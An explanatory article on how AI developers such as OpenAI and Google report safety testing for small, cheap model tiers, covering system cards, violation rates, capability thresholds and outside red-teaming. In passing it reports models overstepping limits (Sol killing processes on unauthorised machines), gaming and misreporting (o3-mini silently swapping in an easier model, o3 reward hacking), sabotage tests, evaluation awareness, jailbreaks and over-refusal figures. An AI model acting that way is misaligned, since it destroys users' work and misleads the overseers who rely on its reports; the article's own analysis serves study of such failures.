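# How developers report the safety of their smaller and cheaper AI models

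## Small model tiers and the documents that describe their safety

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually sell each generation as a family of models. The flagship is the most capable model in the family at a given time. A small tier is a cheaper, faster model sold beside it, under a name such as mini, nano, Haiku, Flash, Flash-Lite or Luna. Developers often publish a safety document with a new model. It gives test results on how often the model produces forbidden content, how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and whether it could help someone build a weapon. For small tiers, developers publish anything from a full report to nothing.

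The same model name can refer to different tiers in different model families. In the GPT-5.6 family of June 2026, Sol was OpenAI's flagship. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the GPT-6 family, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a mid-priced model between Astra and Luna.

The price difference can be very large. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth of those prices. In June the gap was only fivefold. Willison quotes launch prices of $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1 and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

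### How developers make small models, and who uses them

A developer can make a cheaper model by pretraining a smaller neural network. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A network with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs less arithmetic to produce each token.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs may be finished texts or the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. When they are probabilities, training minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v) at each position, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. The student then learns the teacher's top choice and which other tokens were nearly as probable. In pruning, engineers delete the weights or layers of a trained model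 that contribute least, then retrain the remainder to recover some of the lost quality. Developers can combine all these methods.

A model's price may also not reflect its total size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token, so a large network can be fairly cheap to run.

Developers seldom publish details of how they trained a particular small model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models* reports that OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to those for Astra. That does not establish whether either model was distilled from Astra. These details matter when a developer uses tests of one model as evidence about another. A distilled model may learn much of its teacher's knowledge without refusing the same requests,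 because refusals depend heavily on later training that can differ between the two.

Many people use small tiers without choosing them. Free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan get GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's desktop app, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. A small model may also replace a larger one when a user's quota runs out, as GPT-5 mini did for free ChatGPT users when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. But the cheapest model does not always go to the users who pay least. In the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI gave free users of its work and coding tools the middle model, Terra, and offered Luna only to subscribers on higher plans.

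Businesses use small tiers through an API, which lets other software call a model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists bulk uses such as analysing large collections of documents and classifying customer messages. It also suggests dividing programming work so that Sol settles the plan and Luna writes the code and runs the tests. Luna then works as a subagent, a model that carries out steps set by another model. Small models can also supervise larger ones. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, describes switching a feature called Auto-review to GPT-5.6 Luna. Auto-review checks a coding agent's actions and stops many of the high-risk ones, so a weakness in Luna also weakens oversight of the agent.

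### Types of document

A system card is the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a model release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so readers have to check which model each number describes.

A model card is shorter and follows a standard form. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro covers training data, hardware, intended uses, content safety and frontier safety in about eight pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a longer companion published for this flagship model, explains the methods behind the card's one-page table on severe risks.

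An addendum supplements an existing card when a developer releases a variant or an update, and it can be substantial. For example, the contents list of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes tests with difficult prompts, protections for users under 18, health advice, factual errors and deception of users. OpenAI also issues standalone updates, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October.

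An appendix may include only a table of scores for a small model, with little discussion. A technical report is a research paper on a whole model family. It mostly covers training and performance, and may have one chapter on safety.

### What the tests measure

In a content-policy test, the developer sends a model a set of prompts, and a grader, usually another model, marks each answer that breaks the developer's rules on matters such as hate speech, self-harm or sexual content. The violation rate is the share of answers marked, though some developers report the share of acceptable answers instead. Both figures depend on the prompts, which testers may draw from ordinary traffic or choose because earlier models failed on them. A 5% violation rate on deliberately hard prompts does not mean that 5% of everyday answers break the rules. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model family's system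 card, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift of emphasis towards real traffic. Developers also test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Google adds a check for unjustified refusals, since a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero.

Alignment and agentic tests examine what a model does when it uses tools to carry out a task, such as running code or searching the web. Testers look for broken restrictions, destroyed data, false reports of success, and obedience to hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). In one case in the GPT-5.6 card, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, and killed the processes running there. By thezvi's reading of the card's figures, Sol circumvented restrictions in about one of every 400 agentic coding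 tasks in a way that users would strongly object to. A content-policy test would miss such behaviour because the text the model writes may be harmless.

Good results on safety tests are weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Frontier safety assessments test whether a model is capable of helping to cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, whereas content-policy tests check whether it will produce prohibited content. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google combined multiple-choice science questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts tried to extract help beyond what the web offers. A low multiple-choice score suggests that the model lacks necessary knowledge, but a high score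 does not show that it could guide someone through producing a weapon. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

Even a flagship model's safety assessment can be based partly on tests of other models. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited checks on the final one. It also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, which had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conclusion based on tests of another model is a carried-over assessment, and it may be the only evidence available for small tiers.

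### The developers' capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security holes in many strongly defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without a human directing each step. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote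 its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to add security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but its November GPT-6.2 card still uses High and Critical. Its cards from before April 2025 used the grades differently. In the card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI used four grades from Low to Critical and ruled out releasing any model still above Medium after safeguards. OpenAI can now release a model rated High if it meets certain conditions.

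Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3 in September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example, if it could help people with low to medium resources in ways that add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets an alert threshold below each level, and a model that passes it may reach the level before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the level. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model at its first external release, and later versions only if they bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Whether a Flash model is tested therefore depends largely on whether Google treats it as a new frontier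 model or as a version of one it has already tested.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

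### Why a relative score reveals little alone

A relative score gives only the change in violation rate from an earlier model, without either model's actual rate. A rise of 5 percentage points could mean that the rate went from 1% to 6%, making violations six times as frequent, or from 40% to 45%, an increase of one eighth. In the first case, the new model is much less reliable than an earlier one that almost always followed the rules, while in the second, both models were poor.

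The starting rate also affects how far a reader can trust the change. If each model answers 200 prompts and the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its random variation, is about 4.9 points at rates near 40%, so a 5-point rise could easily be chance. For a move from 1% to 6%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and chance is a poor explanation. Readers also can't judge this from a relative score reported without the number of prompts.

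A fall is slightly more informative, because no rate can go below zero. Google lists a fall of 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on text prompts. If that figure counts violations, the older model broke the rules on at least 10.4% of those prompts. Readers cannot add up changes across successive cards, because Google DeepMind revises its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

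### Seven questions for any report

1. Was the report out at launch? Customers cannot weigh results that appear weeks later. Many models first reach the public as a preview and only later come to general availability, as a stable product, so the date to compare is that of the first public access.

2. Are there results for this model itself? In a card that covers a family, the flagship's scores may stand in for those of its siblings.

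3. Are the scores absolute? A useful result gives the rate, the number of prompts and some account of how hard they were.

4. Did the developer test this model for dangerous capabilities? A carried-over assessment is reasonable if the model that underwent the tests is at least as capable in the area concerned, but the developer should show that it is. Ratings within a family can differ by area: OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical in cybersecurity, but only Astra at High in self-improvement.

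5. Did the developer test alignment and agentic behaviour? Results carry over less well here than for dangerous capabilities. A weaker model has less power to do harm, but it may be just as careless with a user's files, or more so.

6. Does the developer state regressions, meaning results worse than those of the model being replaced, and explain them? In the GPT-6.2 card OpenAI wrote that it had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance and had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response.

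7. Did outsiders test it, and can readers see what they found? For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI named the security firm Irregular and gave its counts, including 19 of 197 challenges solved on one difficult set. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro summarises the findings of outside testers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without naming them.

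## OpenAI in early 2025: full reports for o3-mini and o4-mini, none for GPT-4.1 mini and nano

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano without a system card. Two days later it released the flagship o3 and the small o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They came with a 33-page system card that has separate results for each. OpenAI had also published a full card for o4-mini's predecessor, o3-mini, in January. Its stated reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 applied to the largest model in that family as well as the two smaller ones, so it was not based on size.

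The scores from these months don't describe OpenAI's current small models, which come from later families. OpenAI retired o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026. The old cards still show how much a developer can publish about a cheap model when it chooses to.

### The o3-mini card

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, before the larger o3. OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time was o1, and o3-mini followed the small model o1-mini. In the system card, OpenAI gave absolute scores and compared o3-mini mostly with o1-mini and GPT-4o, its general chat model.

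On the standard set of prompts asking for forbidden content, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1-mini all scored 1.00 after rounding, which means they gave almost no unsafe answers. On a harder set, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts, o3-mini to 10% and o1-mini to 7%. OpenAI stressed o3-mini's improvement over GPT-4o, but customers upgrading from o1-mini got a model that did slightly worse. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, o3-mini answered 88% and o1-mini answered 95%.

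In an appendix, OpenAI compares the released o3-mini with a version that had not been through safety training. On hard prompts about sexual exploitation, the version without safety training gave acceptable answers 52% of the time, compared with 93% for the released one. But in one XSTest category, which asks harmless questions about discrimination in nonsensical contexts, safety training reduced the share of questions answered from 100% to 48%.

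OpenAI ran four sets of jailbreaks. Every model scored 0.95 or above on three of them, so those sets hardly distinguished the models. The fourth, an academic benchmark called StrongReject, measured how safe each model remained against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored 0.72 and 0.73 on it, far above the 0.37 scored by GPT-4o, a general chat model.

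OpenAI tested for factual errors with PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. o3-mini answered 21.7% correctly and made something up in 14.8% of cases, against 19.6% and 27.4% for o1-mini. The table's third column, with a hallucination rate of 52.4%, is headed "GPT 4o-mini", but the text beside it refers to GPT-4o, so it is unclear which model produced those figures. In the tests for social stereotypes, o3-mini regressed on ambiguous questions, where the right response is that nobody can tell, with the score falling from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI wrote that it had also regressed slightly on questions with a clear answer, but in the table that score rose from 0.94 to 0.96. Readers can catch these kinds of mistakes only when a developer publishes the underlying numbers.

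OpenAI also had external red teamers write requests that they expected to produce harmful output. The red teamers saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini side by side, without knowing which model had written which. They then judged which answers were safer, as did other red teamers and a data-labelling company. The labelling company's raters judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 82.4% of comparisons and split almost exactly evenly between o3-mini and o1. These results cover only conversations in which someone thought at least one answer was unsafe, so they rank the models but don't measure how often each one gives unsafe answers.

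o3-mini compared less favorably with the flagship, o1, in a public jailbreaking contest run with the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, about as often as against o1-mini and GPT-4o, but only 1.9% of the time against o1. An attack counted as a success only if OpenAI's moderation system flagged the output and a second classifier found it harmful or complete enough to act on.

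Both exercises used a near-final version of o3-mini. OpenAI made small changes in later training and decided that the conclusions still held for the released model. Carrying over the assessment was fairly safe because both versions shared a base model and OpenAI reran nearly all the automated tests on the final one.

### The first Medium rating for autonomy

Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity. It said this small model was its first to reach Medium on autonomy, a rating that o1, the flagship sold alongside it, had not reached.

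The autonomy category covered a model's ability to acquire resources, run copies of itself and speed up AI research. The rating was based mainly on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI used 477 of these tasks. o3-mini solved 61% with internal tools for editing and debugging files. With Agentless, the simpler software OpenAI had used for its other models, o3-mini solved 39% and o1 solved 48%.

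These figures make the "first" less clear-cut. In the only set-up used for both models, o3-mini did worse than o1. Its high score came from a version slightly different from the final one, using better tools that OpenAI did not report trying with o1. Part of the rise from Low to Medium may therefore come from a better test of the new model. OpenAI warned that all such results are lower bounds, since more elaborate tools could reveal more ability.

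o3-mini did worse on several other tests. It solved 92% of the coding questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, but these are one-hour problems. It scored 0% when asked to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code, because it kept trying to call a tool that did not exist, despite repeated correction. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, the older o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions when given ten attempts, more than ten percentage points ahead of o3-mini.

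In another test, o3-mini had to set up a server running a particular language model, Mistral 7B. The automatic grader passed some attempts, but when OpenAI's staff inspected them, they found large parts of the work missing. In several runs, o3-mini had quietly used an easier model instead. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes. The result is evidence about ability, but it also shows a small model leaving a job unfinished in a way the automatic grader missed, which matters to customers who run it unsupervised.

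o3-mini did better against the flagship, o1, in the biology tests. PhD biologists compared the models' answers with those of human experts, and rated the o3-mini version without refusal training above both the equivalent version of o1 and the experts for accuracy, clarity and ease of carrying out in a laboratory. But on 108 questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, o3-mini scored 18% without safety training and 23% with it, while the median expert scored 42%. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill.

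Ten specialists in radiological and nuclear risks held 123 conversations with the version without refusals. They first rated eight conversations High, but later expert reviews lowered all eight ratings. In cybersecurity, o3-mini solved 21% of professional-level hacking exercises within 12 attempts, which OpenAI considered too little for a Medium rating.

### What the joint card tested on o4-mini

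For the April release, OpenAI (2025) wrote one system card for o3 and o4-mini and ran almost every test on both. The tables for content safety, jailbreaks, factual errors, images, stereotypes and obedience to instructions have separate columns for o3, o4-mini and o1. OpenAI also assessed both models, including versions trained to answer dangerous requests, for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks.

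Outside organisations also tested o3 and o4-mini. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can work on their own, spent 15 days testing early versions. It estimated that o3 completes tasks that take people about 1 hour 30 minutes half the time, and that o4-mini does the same for tasks that take about 1 hour 15 minutes. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones, while o4-mini solved 14 easy and 9 medium ones. Neither solved any of the four hard ones. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, put both models in situations where they could secretly work against their instructions. OpenAI also gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to both models.

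The card includes o4-mini in nearly all its tables, but some of its written findings cover only o3, so readers have to infer how they apply to o4-mini. METR found reward hacking, in which a model tampers with the scoring of a task instead of doing it, in roughly 1% of all attempts by o3, but in 5 of 24 attempts at one task about making a computation run faster. The card gives no such rate for o4-mini. METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk and Pattern Labs' conclusion about help for a moderately skilled attacker both name only o3. Apollo did publish separate scores for sabotaging other AI systems when told to, averaging 0.58 for o3, 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for o3-mini.

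Under the new version of the Framework, OpenAI decided that neither model reached High in any category. It no longer rated persuasion, so o4-mini has no rating to compare with o3-mini's Medium. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it added a monitor that could block answers on the subject. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations that red teamers had flagged, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after a block.

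The smaller model sometimes did better. On PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research from scratch, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 18%. The larger model led as usual in the hacking exercises, where o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges and o4-mini 41%. o4-mini's share was still about twice o3-mini's three months earlier, although the exercises were not identical. Testing only o3, the flagship, would have given a rough idea of o4-mini's dangerous abilities but would have been wrong on particular tests.

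### Where o4-mini did worse

o4-mini and o3 performed similarly on ordinary content safety. o4-mini gave acceptable answers to 90% of the hard prompts and o3 to 92%. The gap was larger for extremist propaganda, where o4-mini scored 0.93 and o3 scored 1.00, but OpenAI explained that this category had only 30 prompts and o4-mini had refused 28 of them.

However, o4-mini hallucinated more than o3 and o1 on two tests of factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20% correctly and hallucinated on 79%. o3 answered 49% correctly and hallucinated on 51%, while o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 44%. On PersonQA, the hallucination rates were 48% for o4-mini, 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. OpenAI said it expected o4-mini's result because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more".

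This may explain much of the gap between o4-mini and o3, but it cannot explain the gap between o4-mini and the small model before it. In the January card, o3-mini's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 14.8%, less than a third of o4-mini's, even though o3-mini had less of the knowledge tested, answering 21.7% of questions correctly against o4-mini's 36%. The two rates for each model never add up to more than 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all the questions. If so, o3-mini gave no answer to about 64% of them and o4-mini to only 16%, which means o4-mini was much more likely to guess. OpenAI said that o3 similarly made more claims than o1, both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research.

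The April card has no column for o3-mini in these tables, so a customer replacing o3-mini with o4-mini would have had to compare the two documents. The following table compares them on the tests that appear in both. The o1 scores are a rough control, because a change in the test itself should usually change them too.

| Test (1.00 is best, except for hallucination) | o3-mini, January | o4-mini, April | o1, January | o1, April |
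|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to hard prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 | not given | 0.92 |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 0.92 | 0.81 | not given | 0.86 |
| PersonQA, correct answers | 0.22 | 0.36 | not given | 0.47 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.48 | not given | 0.16 |
| Stereotype test, ambiguous questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Puts system message above developer message | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
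| Puts system message above user message | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Maths tutor keeps back the answer, rule in system message | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Does not utter a banned phrase, attack in developer message | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Does not reveal a password, attack in developer message | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The lower half of the table covers what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, in which models are trained to obey system messages first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product, then those of the user. In the tutoring test, a user tries to trick the model into giving away the solution to a maths problem. o4-mini withheld the solution 69% of the time, o3 91% and o1 every time. OpenAI described o4-mini as "slightly worse" on the hierarchy overall and again attributed this to its size. A harder test is unlikely to explain the drop from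 o3-mini's 88%, since o1's score rose over the same period. Size doesn't easily explain the drop either, since o3-mini was also a small model. o4-mini did improve at guarding passwords.

Some scores in the full system cards for o3-mini and o4-mini aren't comparable. On StrongReject, o3-mini scored 0.73 in January and o4-mini scored 0.96 in April. The January score covered only the strongest jailbreaks for each prompt, while OpenAI described the April score as the share of all answers that were not unsafe. The two scores therefore don't establish a large improvement.

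### GPT-4.1, mini and nano

GPT-4.1 was a family of general-purpose models without the long reasoning of the o-series. At launch, GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, mini cost $0.40 and $1.60, and nano cost $0.10 and $0.40. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* covers coding, instruction following, long documents, images, customers' experiences and prices, but has no passage on safety testing. OpenAI also didn't disclose the models' sizes or how it had trained them, according to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, so nobody outside the company could judge how closely mini and nano resembled the large model.

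The post does contain claims that bear on safety. OpenAI promoted the GPT-4.1 family as better for building agents that carry out tasks for users, including resolving customer requests with little supervision. It wrote that mini matched or beat GPT-4o on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost, and suggested nano for classification and text completion. It also announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API within three months because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities.

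OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives results for forbidden content, jailbreaks and unjustified refusals. The model did poorly on a set of harmless requests that combined text and images, complying with only 31% of them. Customers who followed OpenAI's advice therefore moved from a model with published weaknesses to one whose weaknesses OpenAI had not reported.

The instruction-following scores are the nearest thing to a safety measurement in the launch post. On OpenAI's own hard test, GPT-4.1 scored 49.1%, mini 45.1% and nano 31.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to earlier instructions over a long conversation, they scored 38.3%, 35.8% and 15.0%. Businesses often write their safeguards as instructions, such as a list of subjects a chatbot must not discuss. Nano's lower scores are therefore a good reason to test it separately from GPT-4.1, although they do not show how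 often it would break such a rule under attack.

### Whether "not frontier" was a good enough reason

*Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report because it was not a "frontier" model. When a reporter asked for more, a spokesperson pointed to two texts, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest*. The first, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, covers only severe harms and releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not cover. The second, a 2023 post on governance, limits OpenAI's commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

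OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 mini and nano added little risk from dangerous knowledge. In OpenAI's own table of results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, mini 65.0% and nano 50.3%, while o1 scored 75.7% and o3-mini 77.2%. OpenAI had already examined o3-mini in detail for help with biological weapons, and it seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 mini could have added much to the help o3-mini offered. But this argument relies on one general science test. OpenAI did not present it as a carried-over assessment, which would have taken only a paragraph and could have included any internal results that supported it.

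The coding scores fit the argument less well. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-4.1 at 54.6% and o3-mini at 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the test that had raised o3-mini's autonomy rating to Medium. GPT-4.1 mini scored 23.6%, and there is no score for nano. These results suggest that the largest GPT-4.1 model should have had a stated rating under the older scheme, although a Medium rating would not have stopped its release. They give no sign that either small model was close to Medium.

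It is also unclear which version of the Framework applied to GPT-4.1. OpenAI called o3 and o4-mini the first launch under version 2, which would leave GPT-4.1, released two days earlier, under the previous version. But the spokesperson cited passages from the new version, and CyberScoop describes GPT-4.1 as the first model released after OpenAI announced the change. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models are necessary. He thought it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away.

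OpenAI's treatment of o3-mini does not fit the 2023 criterion well. The model scored below o1 on virology questions, expert nuclear knowledge and the common set-up for SWE-bench, so it was hardly more powerful overall than existing frontier models, but OpenAI still gave it a full system card. The full card for o4-mini is easier to defend under the criterion, since METR found that both April reasoning models outperformed other public models at working autonomously.

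The larger weakness of relying on the word "frontier" is that a model doesn't need to be at the frontier to fail on content safety. The Framework is about severe harm, while most of the pages on content safety in the o3-mini and o4-mini cards cover hate speech, advice on self-harm, sexual content, invented facts about real people, and users who persuade a model to break its rules. In its account of o4-mini, OpenAI says smaller models hallucinate more and usually follow instructions less well, which makes separate results for small tiers more useful on these problems.

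Low prices also matter for misuse. Generating a million different fraudulent messages of 300 tokens each would cost $2,400 with GPT-4.1 and $120 with nano, before the small cost of the input. Nano may write less convincing messages, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch a customer who sends so many requests. But the harm at that scale depends on how often the model refuses, how well it writes and how much it costs to run, which a test for help with weapons doesn't measure.

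### What outside testers found

With no report from OpenAI, others published their own results. SplxAI, which sells red teaming for AI systems, had already tested GPT-4o using a financial adviser chatbot with 11 written security rules, and it ran the same chatbot on GPT-4.1. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, SplxAI concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit prompts. When the testers added OpenAI's recommendations to the existing prompt, the errors persisted and in some cases increased. Rewriting the prompt from scratch worked better, but took a specialist team four to five hours.

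The comparison put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because SplxAI had written the original prompt for another model, but it was also realistic. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to upgrade from GPT-4o, since OpenAI presented the new model as a kind of successor. He found that GPT-4.1 did well on narrow tasks, but that it was difficult to spell out everything it must not do. However, "three times as likely" is only a relative result and does not give the absolute rate for either model.

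A group led by the AI researcher Owain Evans found that, after further training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, such as gender roles, more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. This matters much more to businesses that train OpenAI's models on their own data than to people who use GPT-4.1 as supplied.

Neither finding establishes how safe the small tiers are. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, published figures for them. Its *GPT-4.1 mini Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 25.9% over 39 categories of test, and its *GPT-4.1 nano Security Report* gives 36.5%. Nano, the cheapest model, also scored higher in the trust and safety group, by 41% to 26%. Promptfoo's tests include deliberate attacks and its categories differ from OpenAI's, so a 26% pass rate here can't be compared with the 90% that o4-mini achieved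 on OpenAI's hard prompts. But nano's higher scores are a reason not to assume that safety falls steadily as models get smaller.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025, a month after the GPT-4.1 launch. It covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy, according to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025). The "frontier" argument had not addressed these subjects. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the page, where OpenAI explained that system cards describe a model at launch and that the hub would let it keep sharing results. Engadget also expected regular updates in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

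On the same day, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, though it had said in April that the model would be available only through the API. Paying subscribers got the large model. GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had launched for software developers with no safety results, replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including free ones.

eWeek reported that in the hub's first scores, most models got about 0.99 for declining harmful prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo and two older versions of GPT-4o slightly lower. On harmless requests, o3-mini did best at 0.80 and the others ranged from 0.65 to 0.79. These ranges do not show how GPT-4.1 mini or nano did, or whether each was scored separately. Scores of 0.99 also do little to distinguish the models, like the perfect marks on the standard set in the o3-mini card.

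OpenAI can update the hub when a model changes after launch, which is an advantage over a system card. For GPT-4.1, the hub took the place of a card, but it appeared after developers had been building on the models for a month. Its four groups of tests also do not cover dangerous capabilities or unsupervised work with tools, although OpenAI had advertised the family for agents.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the OpenAI models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. o4-mini thus got a second round of outside testing, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano were again left out. That same month OpenAI released their successors, GPT-5 mini and nano, and put results for the smaller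 GPT-5 models in an appendix to the flagship's system card.

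## Gemini 2.5 Flash and the decline in Google's own safety scores

In spring 2025, Google published safety results for its small tier, while OpenAI had released none for GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Google's results showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it replaced. The stable release in June did worse than the April preview.

### Late cards in early 2025

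Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 model family expands with Flash-Lite and Pro*. Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* dates the model's general release to 5 February 2025. Google published the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April, almost ten weeks after the general release.

Google was also late with the model card for its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released without one in late March. A spokesperson said on 2 April that model cards were "forthcoming", but Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that none had appeared a week later. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that, without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests.

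Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April. It gave three content-safety scores, all relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave no results on dangerous capabilities, which Google promised to include in a later report. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". By 9 May, Google had added a long section on frontier safety.

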